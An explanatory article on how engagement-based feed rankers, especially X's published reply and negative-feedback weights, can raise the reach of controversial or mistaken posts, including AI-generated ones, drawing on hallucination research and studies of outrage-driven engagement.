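# How ranking by replies rewards controversy, and why errors in AI-generated posts can draw attention

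## Feeds, engagement and AI-generated posts

A social media feed is the stream of posts a person sees when opening an app such as Facebook, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter). Most large platforms order the feed with a ranker, a system that estimates how likely a particular viewer is to react to each available post and puts the posts with the highest estimates near the top. A reaction may be a like, a repost or a written reply, and a reply usually counts whether its writer agrees or objects. If objections help a post spread, a post with an obvious mistake could spread further because people reply to correct it, and its publisher would have less reason to check for mistakes beforehand. Generative AI, software that produces text, pictures and video on request, makes this concern more pressing because it produces polished posts at almost no cost, and some of them are wrong.

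### How a feed is built

In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes three ways a post can reach people. Under the subscription model, users see what the accounts they follow publish. Under the network model, they also see what those accounts repost, so a post can pass from person to person. Under the algorithmic model, the platform predicts who will react to a post and shows it to them, even if they have never heard of its author. A "chronological feed" usually means the network model with the newest posts first.

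Real platforms mix all three models, but the mixture has shifted. Twitter ran almost purely on the network model until it introduced a ranked feed in 2016, and Facebook moved later. *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) uses Meta's own quarterly reports to show that posts from Pages the viewer did not follow rose from 8% of feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. As a result, a stranger's mistake can now reach users simply by resembling things they tend to react to, whereas in a chronological feed somebody they follow has to pass it on.

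X is an unusually well-documented example. Its engineers published the code behind the For You feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and the company has since released fuller versions. For You is the default feed and includes posts from accounts that users do not follow.

In its notes to the May version, X (2026) says the process begins by gathering candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the viewer follows. The rest come from a search across the whole platform, in which a model converts the viewer's history of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, does the same for every post, and retrieves the posts whose numbers most closely match the viewer's. This first selection is rough because scoring every post carefully would take far too long. Narayanan puts the usual shortlist at a few hundred posts.

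The system then drops duplicates, old posts, posts the viewer has already seen and anything from accounts the viewer has blocked or muted. A neural network of the kind that powers chatbots scores what is left. For each post, it estimates the probability that the viewer will take each of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, expanding a photo, lingering on the post, and blocking or reporting its author. The system combines these estimates into a single score, lowers the scores of posts from authors who would otherwise fill the screen, then ranks the posts and keeps the highest. A final filter removes deleted posts, spam and violent material before the feed appears on the phone.

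None of the fifteen estimates concerns accuracy. X runs separate classifiers for spam and for breaches of its rules, but a true post and a false one with the same predicted reactions start with the same score. Still, outsiders can infer only so much from published code. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute about Twitter's earlier release in 2023, Narayanan pointed out that the company had withheld its trained models and the data behind them, so outsiders could not work out why a given tweet had reached a given person.

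### Why platforms rank by engagement

Engagement means any recorded action on a post, such as a like, a reply, a repost, a click or time spent viewing. A platform company needs people to keep coming back so that it can sell advertising, but it can't trace next month's revenue to a single post, so these aims don't help a computer choose which posts to show. Engagement gives the platform immediate feedback on every post it displays, and a user who engages is more likely to return and bring in advertising money. Ziv Epstein, who led a study of X feeds, says in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), "Engagement is easy to measure". It is also plentiful. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of how they responded to more than half a million videos.

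A metric can stop reflecting what it is meant to measure. Before 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and creators responded with lurid thumbnails, so the company switched to expected watch time. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives an example from advertising, the prevalence of adverts featuring earwax and toenail fungus. Hardly anyone clicks on any advert, so if even one viewer in a thousand clicks on the fungus out of morbid curiosity, the system counts the advert as a success. It doesn't record how many viewers were repelled.

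On most platforms, viewers engage with fewer than 1% of the posts the system recommends to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. Because engagement is so low, a modest number of irritated replies could make a post look unusually interesting.

### Engagement bait, rage bait and AI slop

Engagement bait is a post made to provoke reactions in order to gain reach. In *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook*, Silverman and Huang (2017) announced that Facebook would start showing such posts to fewer people, and gave the example "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" Facebook exempted requests for help, such as missing-child notices. By early 2019 it had extended the penalty to bait in comments and in the audio of videos. At least one large platform has therefore chosen to discount some engagement when ranking posts.

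Rage bait is content that draws engagement by provoking anger. Oxford University Press' *Oxford Word of the Year 2025 press kit* (2025) reports that use of the term tripled in a year. In Stanford Report's *Why we can't stop clicking on rage bait*, Angèle Christin, a Stanford scholar who studies online creators, says it usually shows someone confidently saying or doing something outrageous, wrong, offensive or gross. A confident falsehood is therefore one of the standard ways to make strangers angry. Christin's example of rage bait is an AI-made video in which President Trump, wearing a gold crown, dumps brown sludge from a plane onto protesters.

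AI slop is low-quality AI-generated content published in volume with little or no checking. Merriam-Webster's definition, quoted in Fortune's *The word of the year is slop, Merriam-Webster says* (2025), is slightly broader because it does not mention checking. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, 2026) lists three typical features: superficial competence with little substance, far less effort than making the same thing without AI, and mass production. One example, which DiResta and Goldstein found on Facebook, is a picture of Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs, with the caption "Made it with my own hands!" It drew 209,000 engagements and more than 4,000 comments, some of which remarked on the absurdity.

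Kommers also defends slop, arguing that people want more content than humans can supply and that slop can carry meaning and identity, as other "low" art forms have done. Whether or not that defence holds, poor quality and error are separate things. A surreal video of a creature turning into a spider and then a giraffe, which 404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms* put at 362 million views, contains no error to correct. Michigan Public (2025) reported on fake clips of celebrities rescuing victims of the July 2025 Texas floods, and people can correct those.

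A post is bait because of its purpose and slop because of its quality and volume, so it can be both. *What is AI slop?* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and Kyrychenko, 2025) describes a Reddit post that was very likely both. The narrator asked whether she had been wrong to tell the fiancé of her husband's affair partner about the affair. The post had stock phrases and an implausible plot, but it drew 6,200 upvotes and over 900 comments and reached the site's front page before moderators removed it. Posts that nobody intended as bait are harder to classify. If someone publishes an AI-generated caption or chart without reading it, the audience reacts to a mistake in it much as it would to a provocation.

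### Why AI output looks finished when it is wrong

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text that nobody has labelled true or false. Spelling, grammar and tone follow very strong patterns, so the model learns them, and mistakes in them disappear as models grow. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so the model can't learn to predict it this way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares this to training a system on labelled photographs, which could teach it to tell cats from dogs but not to work out a pet's date of birth, however long it trained.

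*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) relates a model's error rate to how well its probabilities separate valid statements from errors. The test uses a set of statements, half of them valid and half randomly chosen errors, and classifies a statement as valid if the model assigns it more than a certain probability. The paper proves that the model generates errors at a rate at least about twice the rate at which this method misclassifies statements, minus two correction terms that are small when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this means that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

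Later training should teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests of AI models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". Guessing someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance. OpenAI compared two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1% of them, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A test that counts only right answers would rank the older model higher, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

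Models have improved since then but have not closed the gap. Elite Content Marketer's *AI hallucination statistics*, a secondary compilation, gives Anthropic's June 2026 figures for Claude Sonnet 5 on a different test, without web search. The model answered 46.9% of questions correctly and 26.5% incorrectly, and declined to answer 26.6%.

A model's confident tone comes from the same source as its mistakes. A person who half remembers a date will often write "some time in the autumn, I think", but a model tends to write "September 30" in the same tone as the facts it gets right, so the tone doesn't help readers spot the error.

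AI-generated images probably contain errors for similar reasons. The proof by Kalai and colleagues treats a model as a probability distribution over all plausible examples, both valid and mistaken. Those examples can include images as well as text, so it is reasonable to infer that the proof extends to image generators. An image can have convincing light and texture and still get a small object wrong. One of Facebook's twenty most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023, with 40 million views, was an apparently AI-made image of a kitchen with slightly malformed stove knobs and cabinet handles. Making such an image takes seconds, but checking it for small errors takes as long as it did before.

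### The claim in four links

Jason Koebler of 404 Media, quoted in Pixel Envy's *You Are Just a Guest on Meta’s A.I.-Filled Platforms*, describes spammers who try to make people linger in bafflement, comment in horror or forward the post to a friend, because the algorithm treats each of these as a signal to boost it. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand slop, makes a similar point about likes and shares. Both concern strange or tasteless content. Extending the idea to plain mistakes takes a four-step argument, and each step needs its own test because good evidence for one does not support the next.

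1. *Replies raise a post's score.* This is the best supported link, because platforms have published much of the relevant machinery. What a higher score then does to a post's reach is less certain.

2. *Disagreement and mistakes produce replies.* The case for disagreement is fairly strong: the study that Stanford HAI reports found that X users engage more with posts they disagree with. Mistakes are a separate matter. Most comments on the AI images that DiResta and Goldstein collected had nothing to do with their being artificial, and plenty of people congratulated the imaginary artist. To attract corrections a post needs a visible error, one that a substantial share of ordinary viewers notice.

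3. *Corrections do not cancel the gain.* A correction in the comments is itself a reply, so it may push the post upward. It may also put readers off, or lead the platform to attach a label or cut distribution. Which effect wins depends partly on timing. Facebook did label one AI image as false after the fact-checkers at Congo Check examined it, but that image gathered more than a million engagements, and DiResta and Goldstein suspect its popularity was what brought it to the fact-checkers' attention.

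4. *Publishers therefore have less reason to check.* This is a claim about motives, and the hardest of the four to observe. It is most plausible for creators who live on platform payments that rise with views, since Stanford Report's interview with Christin suggests that they do not much mind whether the attention is friendly. A newspaper or a hospital that publishes the same error has a reputation to lose, and may find that the extra views cost more than they bring in.

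## How a predicted reply becomes reach

X has published its scoring formula and, since August 2026, the numbers that go into it, so anyone can check by hand that a likely reply raises a post's score. Working out a post's audience from its score is harder, because each post competes with the others available to the same viewer.

### The weighted sum

X's ranker turns its estimates of the viewer's likely reactions into one score by a weighted sum. Each estimate is a probability between 0 and 1. The system multiplies it by a weight, a fixed number for that action, and adds up the products:

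score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write the same score as S = Σ wₖpₖ, where pₖ is the probability of action k and wₖ is its weight. Unwelcome actions, such as blocking the author, have negative weights and lower the score. X's notes from May list fifteen actions. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the August code, counts about sixty predictions, including some that aren't probabilities, such as the number of seconds the viewer will spend on the post.

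A neural network learns to estimate the probabilities from records of what users did in the past, while people at the company choose the weights. Li and Gao call estimating the probabilities a forecasting task and choosing the weights a judgment by the platform. X could halve the value of a reply by editing one number, without retraining the network. Platforms edit these numbers often. The code Twitter released in 2023 did not include the weights, because the company stored them separately so that it could adjust them. Narayanan explains this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, and adds that no major social media platform had published such a formula before.

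Because the formula adds up weighted probabilities, a higher probability of one action can make up for a lower probability of another at a fixed rate. With a weight of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, one extra percentage point in the probability of a reply raises the score as much as ten points in the probability of a like. A post can therefore score well even when the viewer is unlikely to enjoy it or press the like button, if the ranker predicts that they will reply.

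Li and Gao worry about the opposite case, in which quick likes and reposts make up for a lack of replies. They describe replying as slow and effortful, since the writer has to read the post, write a response and defend a position, and they suppose that Twitter gave replies a high weight because effort is evidence of quality. But correcting a post's arithmetic also takes effort, and that kind of reply is evidence that the post contains an error.

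### X's weights from 2023 to December 2026

Twitter released its code on 31 March 2023 and revised the weights soon afterwards. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, an early analysis from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), reported that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, now called reposts. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the revised weights as 13.5 for a reply and 1.0 for a retweet. Twitter therefore seems to have halved the reply weight in the revision, unless CSMaP confused retweets with likes, which have a weight of 0.5, exactly 1/27 of 13.5.

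Social Media Today reported in 2023 that the largest positive weight was 75, for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. The *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an interactive guide to the 2023 code, uses −74 for negative feedback, which included muting, blocking and asking to see less of a post or author. *X Just Open Sourced Its Algorithm* gives the weight for a report as roughly −369.

Musk had promised to keep the published code up to date, but Social Media Today notes that nothing changed until January 2026. PPC Land reported that he then promised a new release every four weeks. The January code still left out so much that researchers called it "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The fuller version in May contained the formula without its numerical weights, which X released on 13 August, according to Antipov's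 *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like", 2026). Slashdot, carrying TechCrunch's report, put the expanded codebase at 10 to 15 times its previous size. The August column below follows the full list in Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026). A dash marks a missing value.

| Predicted action | 2023, revised | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
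|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | – |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | probably 5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | – | – |
| Quote | – | 5 | – |
| Copy the link to share it | – | 20 | 20 |
| Send by direct message | – | 5 | 5 |
| Follow the author | – | 4 | 4 |
| Click into the post | 11 with a reply or like, 10 with a two-minute stay | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Open the author's profile | 12 with a like or reply | 0 | – |
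| "Not interested" | −74, shared with mute and block | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | see above | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Block the author | see above | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

The December figure for a reply is inferred. In August, X added 15 to the reply weight for original posts when the author and the viewer follow each other, bringing the total to 20. The total was still 20 in December, so the basic weight had probably stayed at 5.

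Over these three and a half years, the reply weight fell from 27 times the like weight in 2023 to 10 times in August 2026 and about 7 times in December. Copying a link became the most valuable ordinary action. The August list does not include the special reward for replies that draw in the author, which gave people a reason to start arguments under their own posts and keep them going.

X increased the size of the "not interested" weight by a tenth twice, from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −52.27 in mid-October, then moved it to −53.07 in early November and −55.72 about a month later. The like weight rose by more in proportion, so the number of likes needed to offset one "not interested" fell from 86 to 79. For a post that depends on replies, the comparison with the reply weight matters more. Negative feedback weighed about 5.5 times as much as a reply in 2023, 8.6 times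 in August 2026 and, if the reply weight did stay at 5, 11 times in December.

### Why one reply does not equal 27 likes

When people saw the 2023 weights, many divided 13.5 by 0.5 and concluded that one reply was worth 27 likes. People did the same with the August 2026 weights, dividing 234 by 0.5, and were soon repeating that one report cancels 468 likes. The claim spread so widely that X's engineers added a comment to the code on 14 August to correct it.

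The weights multiply the chance that one particular viewer will act in the future. The division is correct, but it treats them as values for actions that have already happened. If 500 people have already replied to a post, that count is not in the sum. According to X's own notes, quoted in *How the X (Twitter) algorithm works* (Partridge, 2026), the weights "do not scale the raw engagement counts".

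The 2023 numbers support the narrower claim that, for a single viewer, raising the probability of a reply by 0.01 changed the score as much as raising the probability of a like by 0.27. In August 2026, the equivalent rise in the probability of a like was 0.10. Real probabilities rarely change by that much, since most viewers scroll past most posts without interacting with them.

The weights differ so much mainly because some actions are much rarer than others, and a rare action needs a large weight to affect the ranking. Suppose viewers like one post in fifty and report one in a hundred thousand. If both actions had a weight of 1, the report term would be two thousand times smaller than the like term, and reports would have practically no effect on the order of the feed. According to Twitter's documentation, quoted in the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, engineers first set the weights so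 that each action contributed a near-equal amount to the score on average, then tuned them to improve the company's own measures of success.

On a typical post, the possibility of a report subtracts less than half of what the possibility of a like adds, even though a report's weight is 468 times as large as a like's. According to Antipov, X said in its August comment that a viewer's probability of reporting a post is, on average, more than a thousand times lower than the probability of liking it. With a weight of 234, the report term therefore subtracts at most 0.234 times the like probability, while the like term adds 0.5 times that probability.

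The same test is rougher for replies, but it suggests that the 2023 weight did more than make up for their rarity. In the X study by Epstein and his colleagues, replies were 6.8% of participants' interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*. Participants therefore liked posts at most about fourteen times as often as they replied. The 2023 weight for a reply was 27 times that of a like, about double what rarity could explain, so Twitter probably also valued replies for their own sake. Rarity alone could explain the August 2026 ratio of 10. The study covers only one group of participants, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

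### Two posts, one with a mistake

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the weights. Two posts on the same subject compete for a place in a viewer's feed, and one contains a visible error. The ranker predicts that the viewer is half as likely to like the one with the error and six times as likely to reply to it.

| | Accurate post | Post with a visible error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.04 | 0.02 |
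| Probability of a reply | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Probability of a repost | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Probability of "not interested" or other negative feedback | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Like term, August 2026 (× 0.5) | 0.0200 | 0.0100 |
| Reply term (× 5) | 0.0100 | 0.0600 |
| Repost term (× 1) | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| Negative term (× −43.2) | −0.0216 | −0.0216 |
| **Score with August 2026 weights** | **0.0124** | **0.0524** |
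| **Score with 2023 weights** | **0.0140** | **0.1390** |

With the August 2026 weights, the mistaken post loses 0.01 on likes and gains 0.05 on replies, so it scores about four times as high as the accurate one. With the 2023 weights it scores about ten times as high. In general, if negative feedback and everything else stay the same, a mistake raises the score whenever the probability of a reply rises by more than a tenth of the amount that the probability of a like falls. With the 2023 weights, the rise only had to exceed one twenty-seventh of that amount.

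A small rise in negative feedback can reverse the result. The mistaken post leads by 0.04, and 0.04 divided by 43.2 is about 0.0009, so the lead vanishes if the mistake also raises the probability of "not interested" from 0.0005 to a little over 0.0014. Among 10,000 viewers who behave exactly as the ranker predicts, the mistaken post would get 100 more replies and 200 fewer likes than the accurate one, and ten extra taps on "not interested" would cancel its advantage. It would take 17 with the 2023 weights and, assuming a reply weight of 5, seven with the December weights. Reports have an even greater effect, since a rise of less than 0.0002 in the probability of a report would cancel the August lead.

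A mistake therefore raises a post's score if annoyed viewers reply and lowers it if they hide the post by choosing "not interested." With these weights, if a viewer does both, "not interested" affects the score much more than the reply does.

The scores also depend on the viewer. If another person almost never replies, with a reply probability of 0.0005 for both posts, and the other numbers stay the same, the accurate post scores 0.0049 and the mistaken one −0.0051. JOPR found that when a post's negative predictions outweigh its positive ones, X compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero, below every post with a positive balance. The mistake therefore raises the post's rank for a habitual corrector but lowers it for someone who rarely replies. If the reply predictor, the part of the ranker that estimates how likely the viewer is to reply, can distinguish these two people, a post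 full of errors should go mainly to people who enjoy pointing them out.

This arithmetic shows how much difference it would make if mistakes made replies six times as likely, but it is not evidence that they do.

### From a score to an audience

A post's score matters only relative to the scores of the other posts in the same viewer's pool. JOPR reports that this pool holds a few thousand posts in the August code. The system keeps 50 posts after scoring and shows 35, so it has spares when a later check removes a few.

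Suppose a post needs a score of at least 0.03 to appear in one person's feed. The mistaken post from the example, which scores 0.0524, appears, and the accurate one, which scores 0.0124, does not. If another viewer follows livelier accounts and the cutoff is 0.06, neither post appears. If the cutoff is 0.01, both appear and the mistaken one ranks higher, which helps it only to the extent that people stop scrolling before they reach the other. A post's reach is the total across all viewers, whose cutoffs differ, so quadrupling its score could multiply its audience by much more than four or barely change it.

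People can easily confuse a post's score with its reach. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of Twitter Blue subscribers' posts by between two and four. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan warned that it would be completely wrong to read this as two to four times the reach. The actual increase could be larger or smaller depending on the user and the post, and only Twitter could know it, if it had run an experiment to measure it.

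Some posts never get past the rough first selection. Many platforms make that selection with a version of the final ranking model that needs less computation, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022). On those platforms, predicted engagement affects both whether a post enters the pool and where it ranks within it. On X, a stranger's post that doesn't match anyone's past activity won't enter many pools, even if many people might have corrected it.

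After the sum, X makes further adjustments that reduce what a mistake can gain. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, so the mistaken post would drop from 0.0524 to 0.0393 if it came from a stranger. That is still higher than the 0.0124 for an accurate post by someone the viewer follows, but lower than the 0.0424 the accurate post would score if the viewer and its author followed each other and the higher reply weight applied.

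Another adjustment lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author, which matters for AI slop because its publishers depend on volume. An author's first post in a viewer's ranking keeps its full score. The second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, and no post keeps less than 25%. Foreground Digital points out that the penalty applies only when posts land in the same batch, so authors can avoid it by spacing them out. Even if a stranger's mistaken post were the author's fourth in the same batch, both reductions together would leave it with 0.0135, still a little above the accurate post from a followed account. The system also replaces posts that too closely resemble others near the top, which should work against repeated copies of the same AI picture.

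The August code can lift one post from a small account to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in a viewer's feed. The post must have fewer than 1,000 views, and its author fewer than 1,000 followers. Antipov adds that the post must be less than 24 hours old and that some of the settings vary between experimental groups. This gives a new publisher a first set of viewers whether or not the ranker predicts that they will react. How those viewers respond may determine whether anyone else sees the post.

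The final filter can remove a post whatever its score. It applies 26 more checks to posts from strangers than to posts from accounts the viewer follows, so a post can stay visible to its author's followers while disappearing from everyone else's recommendations. Its labels cover spam, malicious links, sexual and violent images, abuse, hate, impersonation and breaches of civic integrity rules, among others. A false claim about an election might break the civic integrity rules, but a wrong date in a post about the Roman Empire would not fall under any of these labels.

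### How replies already written affect later viewers

If the formula never counts replies, people who correct a post must help it some other way, most obviously through training. The ranker learns from what users have done, so when some viewers reply to a post, it can start predicting replies from similar users. X's comments in the August code, as Antipov summarises them, support this for reactions in general, since a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people with similar behaviour. Negative reactions count for ranking only if the person saw the post in the home feed, so a group of users who share a link in a private chat and all report the post shouldn't have the same effect.

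The comments also suggest that corrections spread a post unevenly. A hundred replies from amateur astronomers under a mislabelled picture of Saturn would raise the predicted probability that other amateur astronomers will reply, but perhaps barely change it for people who follow football.

In the 2023 system, past replies fed more directly into the predictions. The model that estimated probabilities took several thousand inputs for each post, and Li and Gao list engagement history among them. In its notes to the May 2026 release, quoted in *X Just Open Sourced Its Algorithm*, X says it removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, leaving the network to learn from sequences of behaviour.

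It is unclear how fast the newer system learns from replies to a single post. The speed matters a great deal for posts with mistakes because X's feed draws mostly on posts from the last day or two. If the ranker took a week to learn that a post drew corrections, the post would be too old to benefit, and the gain would go to the author's next post or to similar posts. One small delay is documented. X can store up to 750 of a viewer's scored candidate posts for three minutes and reuse the scores if the viewer refreshes the feed.

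### Facebook, TikTok and Threads

Facebook put a high value on comments five years before Twitter published its weights. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions" between people. The point values became public in September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied before leaving. A like earned one point, and a reaction such as the angry or laughing face earned five, as did a reshare without added text. A "significant" comment, or a reshare with text, earned thirty. Facebook then adjusted the points depending on whether the users were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

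Facebook gave a comment 30 times the weight of a like, close to Twitter's ratio of 27 to 1 in 2023, and CSMaP noted the resemblance at the time. Unlike Twitter, Facebook justified its ratio as a way to reward conversation between people who knew each other, and it adjusted the points for friends and groups accordingly. But a stranger's angry comment under a publisher's post could still add far more points than a like.

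The Wall Street Journal also described a 2018 email to Facebook from Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, about a BuzzFeed post on things white people say. The post did very well under the new ranking, and many of its comments came from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with one another about race. Peretti complained that the system pressured his staff to make bad content. The Washington Post reported from the same documents that Facebook later reduced the value of some reactions and had cut the weight of the angry face to zero by September 2020.

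In *Ranking and Content*, its current public account, Meta explains that it gathers the posts a person could see, considers thousands of signals about each, and uses these to predict what the person will find most interesting. This is the same outline as X's, but without the weights. The MSI values are therefore good evidence of how Facebook ranked posts in 2018 but weak evidence of how it ranks them now.

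In December 2021, Ben Smith described in the New York Times an internal document that outlined TikTok's ranking formula. The formula multiplies four predictions about a video (the probability of a like, the probability of a comment, the expected viewing time and the probability that it plays) by a value for each, and adds the results. The document did not show how much a comment counted relative to a minute of viewing. Because people mostly watch on TikTok, a comment might count for relatively little. If so, a mistake that made viewers swipe away would reduce a video's reach more than comments correcting it would increase it.

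The evidence is even thinner for Threads, Meta's text-based rival to X. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider posted deliberately irritating material there and got many replies and views. That fits a ranker that favours comments, but it also fits one that favours viewing time, since people linger on things that annoy them. A single writer with an established following can't tell which explanation is right.

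### What the platforms have not disclosed

X's August release includes the code that trains and runs its ranking model, along with synthetic data and small configurations for outsiders to experiment with. Like the 2023 release, it leaves out the user records that the real model learns from. So an outsider can look up the weight of a reply but not the probability of one for any actual post, which is why the comparison of two posts above uses invented numbers. How much a ranking change will help or hurt a given kind of post can't be predicted from the weight change alone, and simulations are the usual substitute.

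X has not published how many extra views a post gets for a given rise in its score, or how accurate the reply predictor is for posts that contain errors. Antipov reports that a pilot tool called Under the Hood gives a random group of established accounts a summary of the labels that may have limited their visibility over the past month. These labels are separate from scores.

The published weights quickly go out of date. The weight for "not interested" had five different values between August and December 2026, and the code allows experiments that give some users different settings. A calculation like the one above therefore holds only for the default settings on a particular day.

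Since 2023, the published lists of weights have contained a single basic weight for a reply, which applies equally whether the reply thanks the author or points out a mistake.

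## Why angry replies count as interest

The reply predictor learns from records of whether each viewer replied to each post they saw. "Thank you, this helped" and "This is nonsense, delete it" both count as replies. The predictor therefore learns which posts a particular person will reply to, and an insult raises its estimates as much as a compliment does. Michael Bernstein, the senior author of Epstein's study of X feeds, told Stanford HAI that people engage with posts "sometimes because we agree with it, and sometimes because we're angry at it", and that platforms misread all of it as a desire for more.

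Other recorded actions give some hint of whether a reply was grateful or angry. A grateful reader will often like the post as well as reply to it, whereas an angry one rarely will and may block the author. The ranker can therefore predict that a viewer is likely to reply to a post but unlikely to like it. But X's formula adds a separate term for each action, so a low chance of a like does not reduce what the predicted reply adds to the score.

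### From one objection to the next post

Suppose a cyclist sees a stranger's post calling for a ban on bicycles on main roads and writes a furious reply. According to PPC Land, the 2026 ranker uses each user's engagement history, including replies, so this reply becomes part of the input the next time the cyclist opens the app. The search for strangers' posts then finds more posts like that one, and the ranker estimates a higher chance that the cyclist will reply to each of them. JOPR found that the system also keeps a longer-lasting representation of each user, so recent behaviour isn't the only influence.

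The reply also becomes training data, so it slightly raises the estimated chance that similar users will reply, including cyclists who have never argued about bicycles.

The cyclist now sees more posts against cycling and has more chances to reply. Each reply supports the higher estimate, and each of these posts the cyclist scrolls past without replying lowers it. If the cyclist answers one in fifty, an accurate predictor should settle near 2%, and the number of these posts the cyclist sees should level off. It will keep growing only if seeing more of them makes the cyclist more likely to answer, or if people start writing more of them because they do well.

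The records also contain nothing about posts the cyclist never saw. If a post about a new cycle path ranks too low to appear, the records gain no evidence that the cyclist would have enjoyed it.

An experiment on TikTok shows how little the viewer's motive matters to this process. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used software to operate accounts. For a topic such as cooking, the software searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results, then went through 200 videos in the For You feed, watching each cooking video to the end and skipping everything else. Software has no likes or dislikes, and a person who watched the same videos in disgust would have left the same record. Cooking made up 89 of the 200 videos, compared with 17 for an account that skipped everything. The figures were 89 and 3 for sports betting, and 76 and 3 for fitness.

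Platform companies have known for years that people often engage with content they don't like. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), the report of a workshop of platform staff and academics, cites a 2018 statement by Mark Zuckerberg. He wrote that people engage more with content as it gets close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

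### Commenting on a post and wanting more of it

The loop matters only if people do reply to posts they object to. Daniel Mochon of Tulane University and Janet Schwartz of Duke University tested this by paying Facebook to show political posts to liberals and conservatives. ERIM's *Outrage Drives Online Users to Engage with Ideology Inconsistent Political Content* reports an audience of more than half a million Americans. According to Dolan (2024), in *The confrontation effect revealed*, the posts took one side or the other on gun control, Obamacare or President Trump. On all three subjects, people were more likely to click and comment on the post they opposed, in some cases four times as likely.

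In another experiment, they showed 802 people a tweet about COVID-19 vaccines that contradicted their views. Some could comment on it, and others could choose to see more from the same author. People were more likely to comment when they disagreed with the tweet and less likely to follow its author. A ranker that treats those comments as interest will show people more of what they would have chosen not to see.

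Writing an angry reply may even calm the person who writes it. In an experiment with 400 people who read tweets by Joe Biden or Donald Trump, those who could answer a tweet they opposed were less outraged afterwards than those who could not. The topic also matters, as people went out of their way to answer opposing views on vaccines but not on smartphone brands.

Evidence from Reddit points the other way. D'Amico and Tabellini studied comments on political news there between June and November 2016, mostly in the site's main political community, and found that users were less willing to engage with news that was uncomfortable for them. This may be because Reddit users choose which community to read, while Mochon and Schwartz's Facebook experiment showed posts to people who had not gone looking for them. X's For You feed also shows people strangers' posts, so it is closer to the Facebook experiment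 in this respect.

Objections can also draw in other people. For *Social Media Comments* (2026), Donati and Song worked with Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation, and first advertised its posts to more than 130,000 Facebook users. People in conservative areas commented more often than people in progressive areas but reacted less often, and their comments were overwhelmingly negative. Still, only about 1.3% of the users reached in conservative areas commented, compared with 0.8% in progressive areas, according to ProMarket.

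The researchers then showed some of these posts to about a million new users, randomly assigned to see them with no comments, supportive comments, opposing comments, or one supportive and one opposing comment. The comments came from real users in the earlier phase, and a filter hid new ones so participants could not influence one another. Posts with opposing comments got about 45% more comments, reactions and shares than posts without comments, and 15% more clicks on the link. Supportive comments had little effect. The increase came mainly from men and from conservative areas, so many of the extra reactions probably came from people who agreed with the opposing comments.

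In a separate experiment with about 5,000 people, comments made participants spend almost 30 seconds longer on the post, whether or not the comments were opposing. Opposing comments also reduced participants' donations to the cause by 7.5%. A ranking system would count the extra time and replies as interest, even though the organisation that published the post lost support.

### Values and amplification on X in 2024

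In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, the study behind Stanford HAI's article, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for the result of this process in real feeds. They recruited 715 active US users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants answered questions about their values and installed a browser extension that collected their For You feed and their Following feed, which contains posts from accounts they have chosen to follow.

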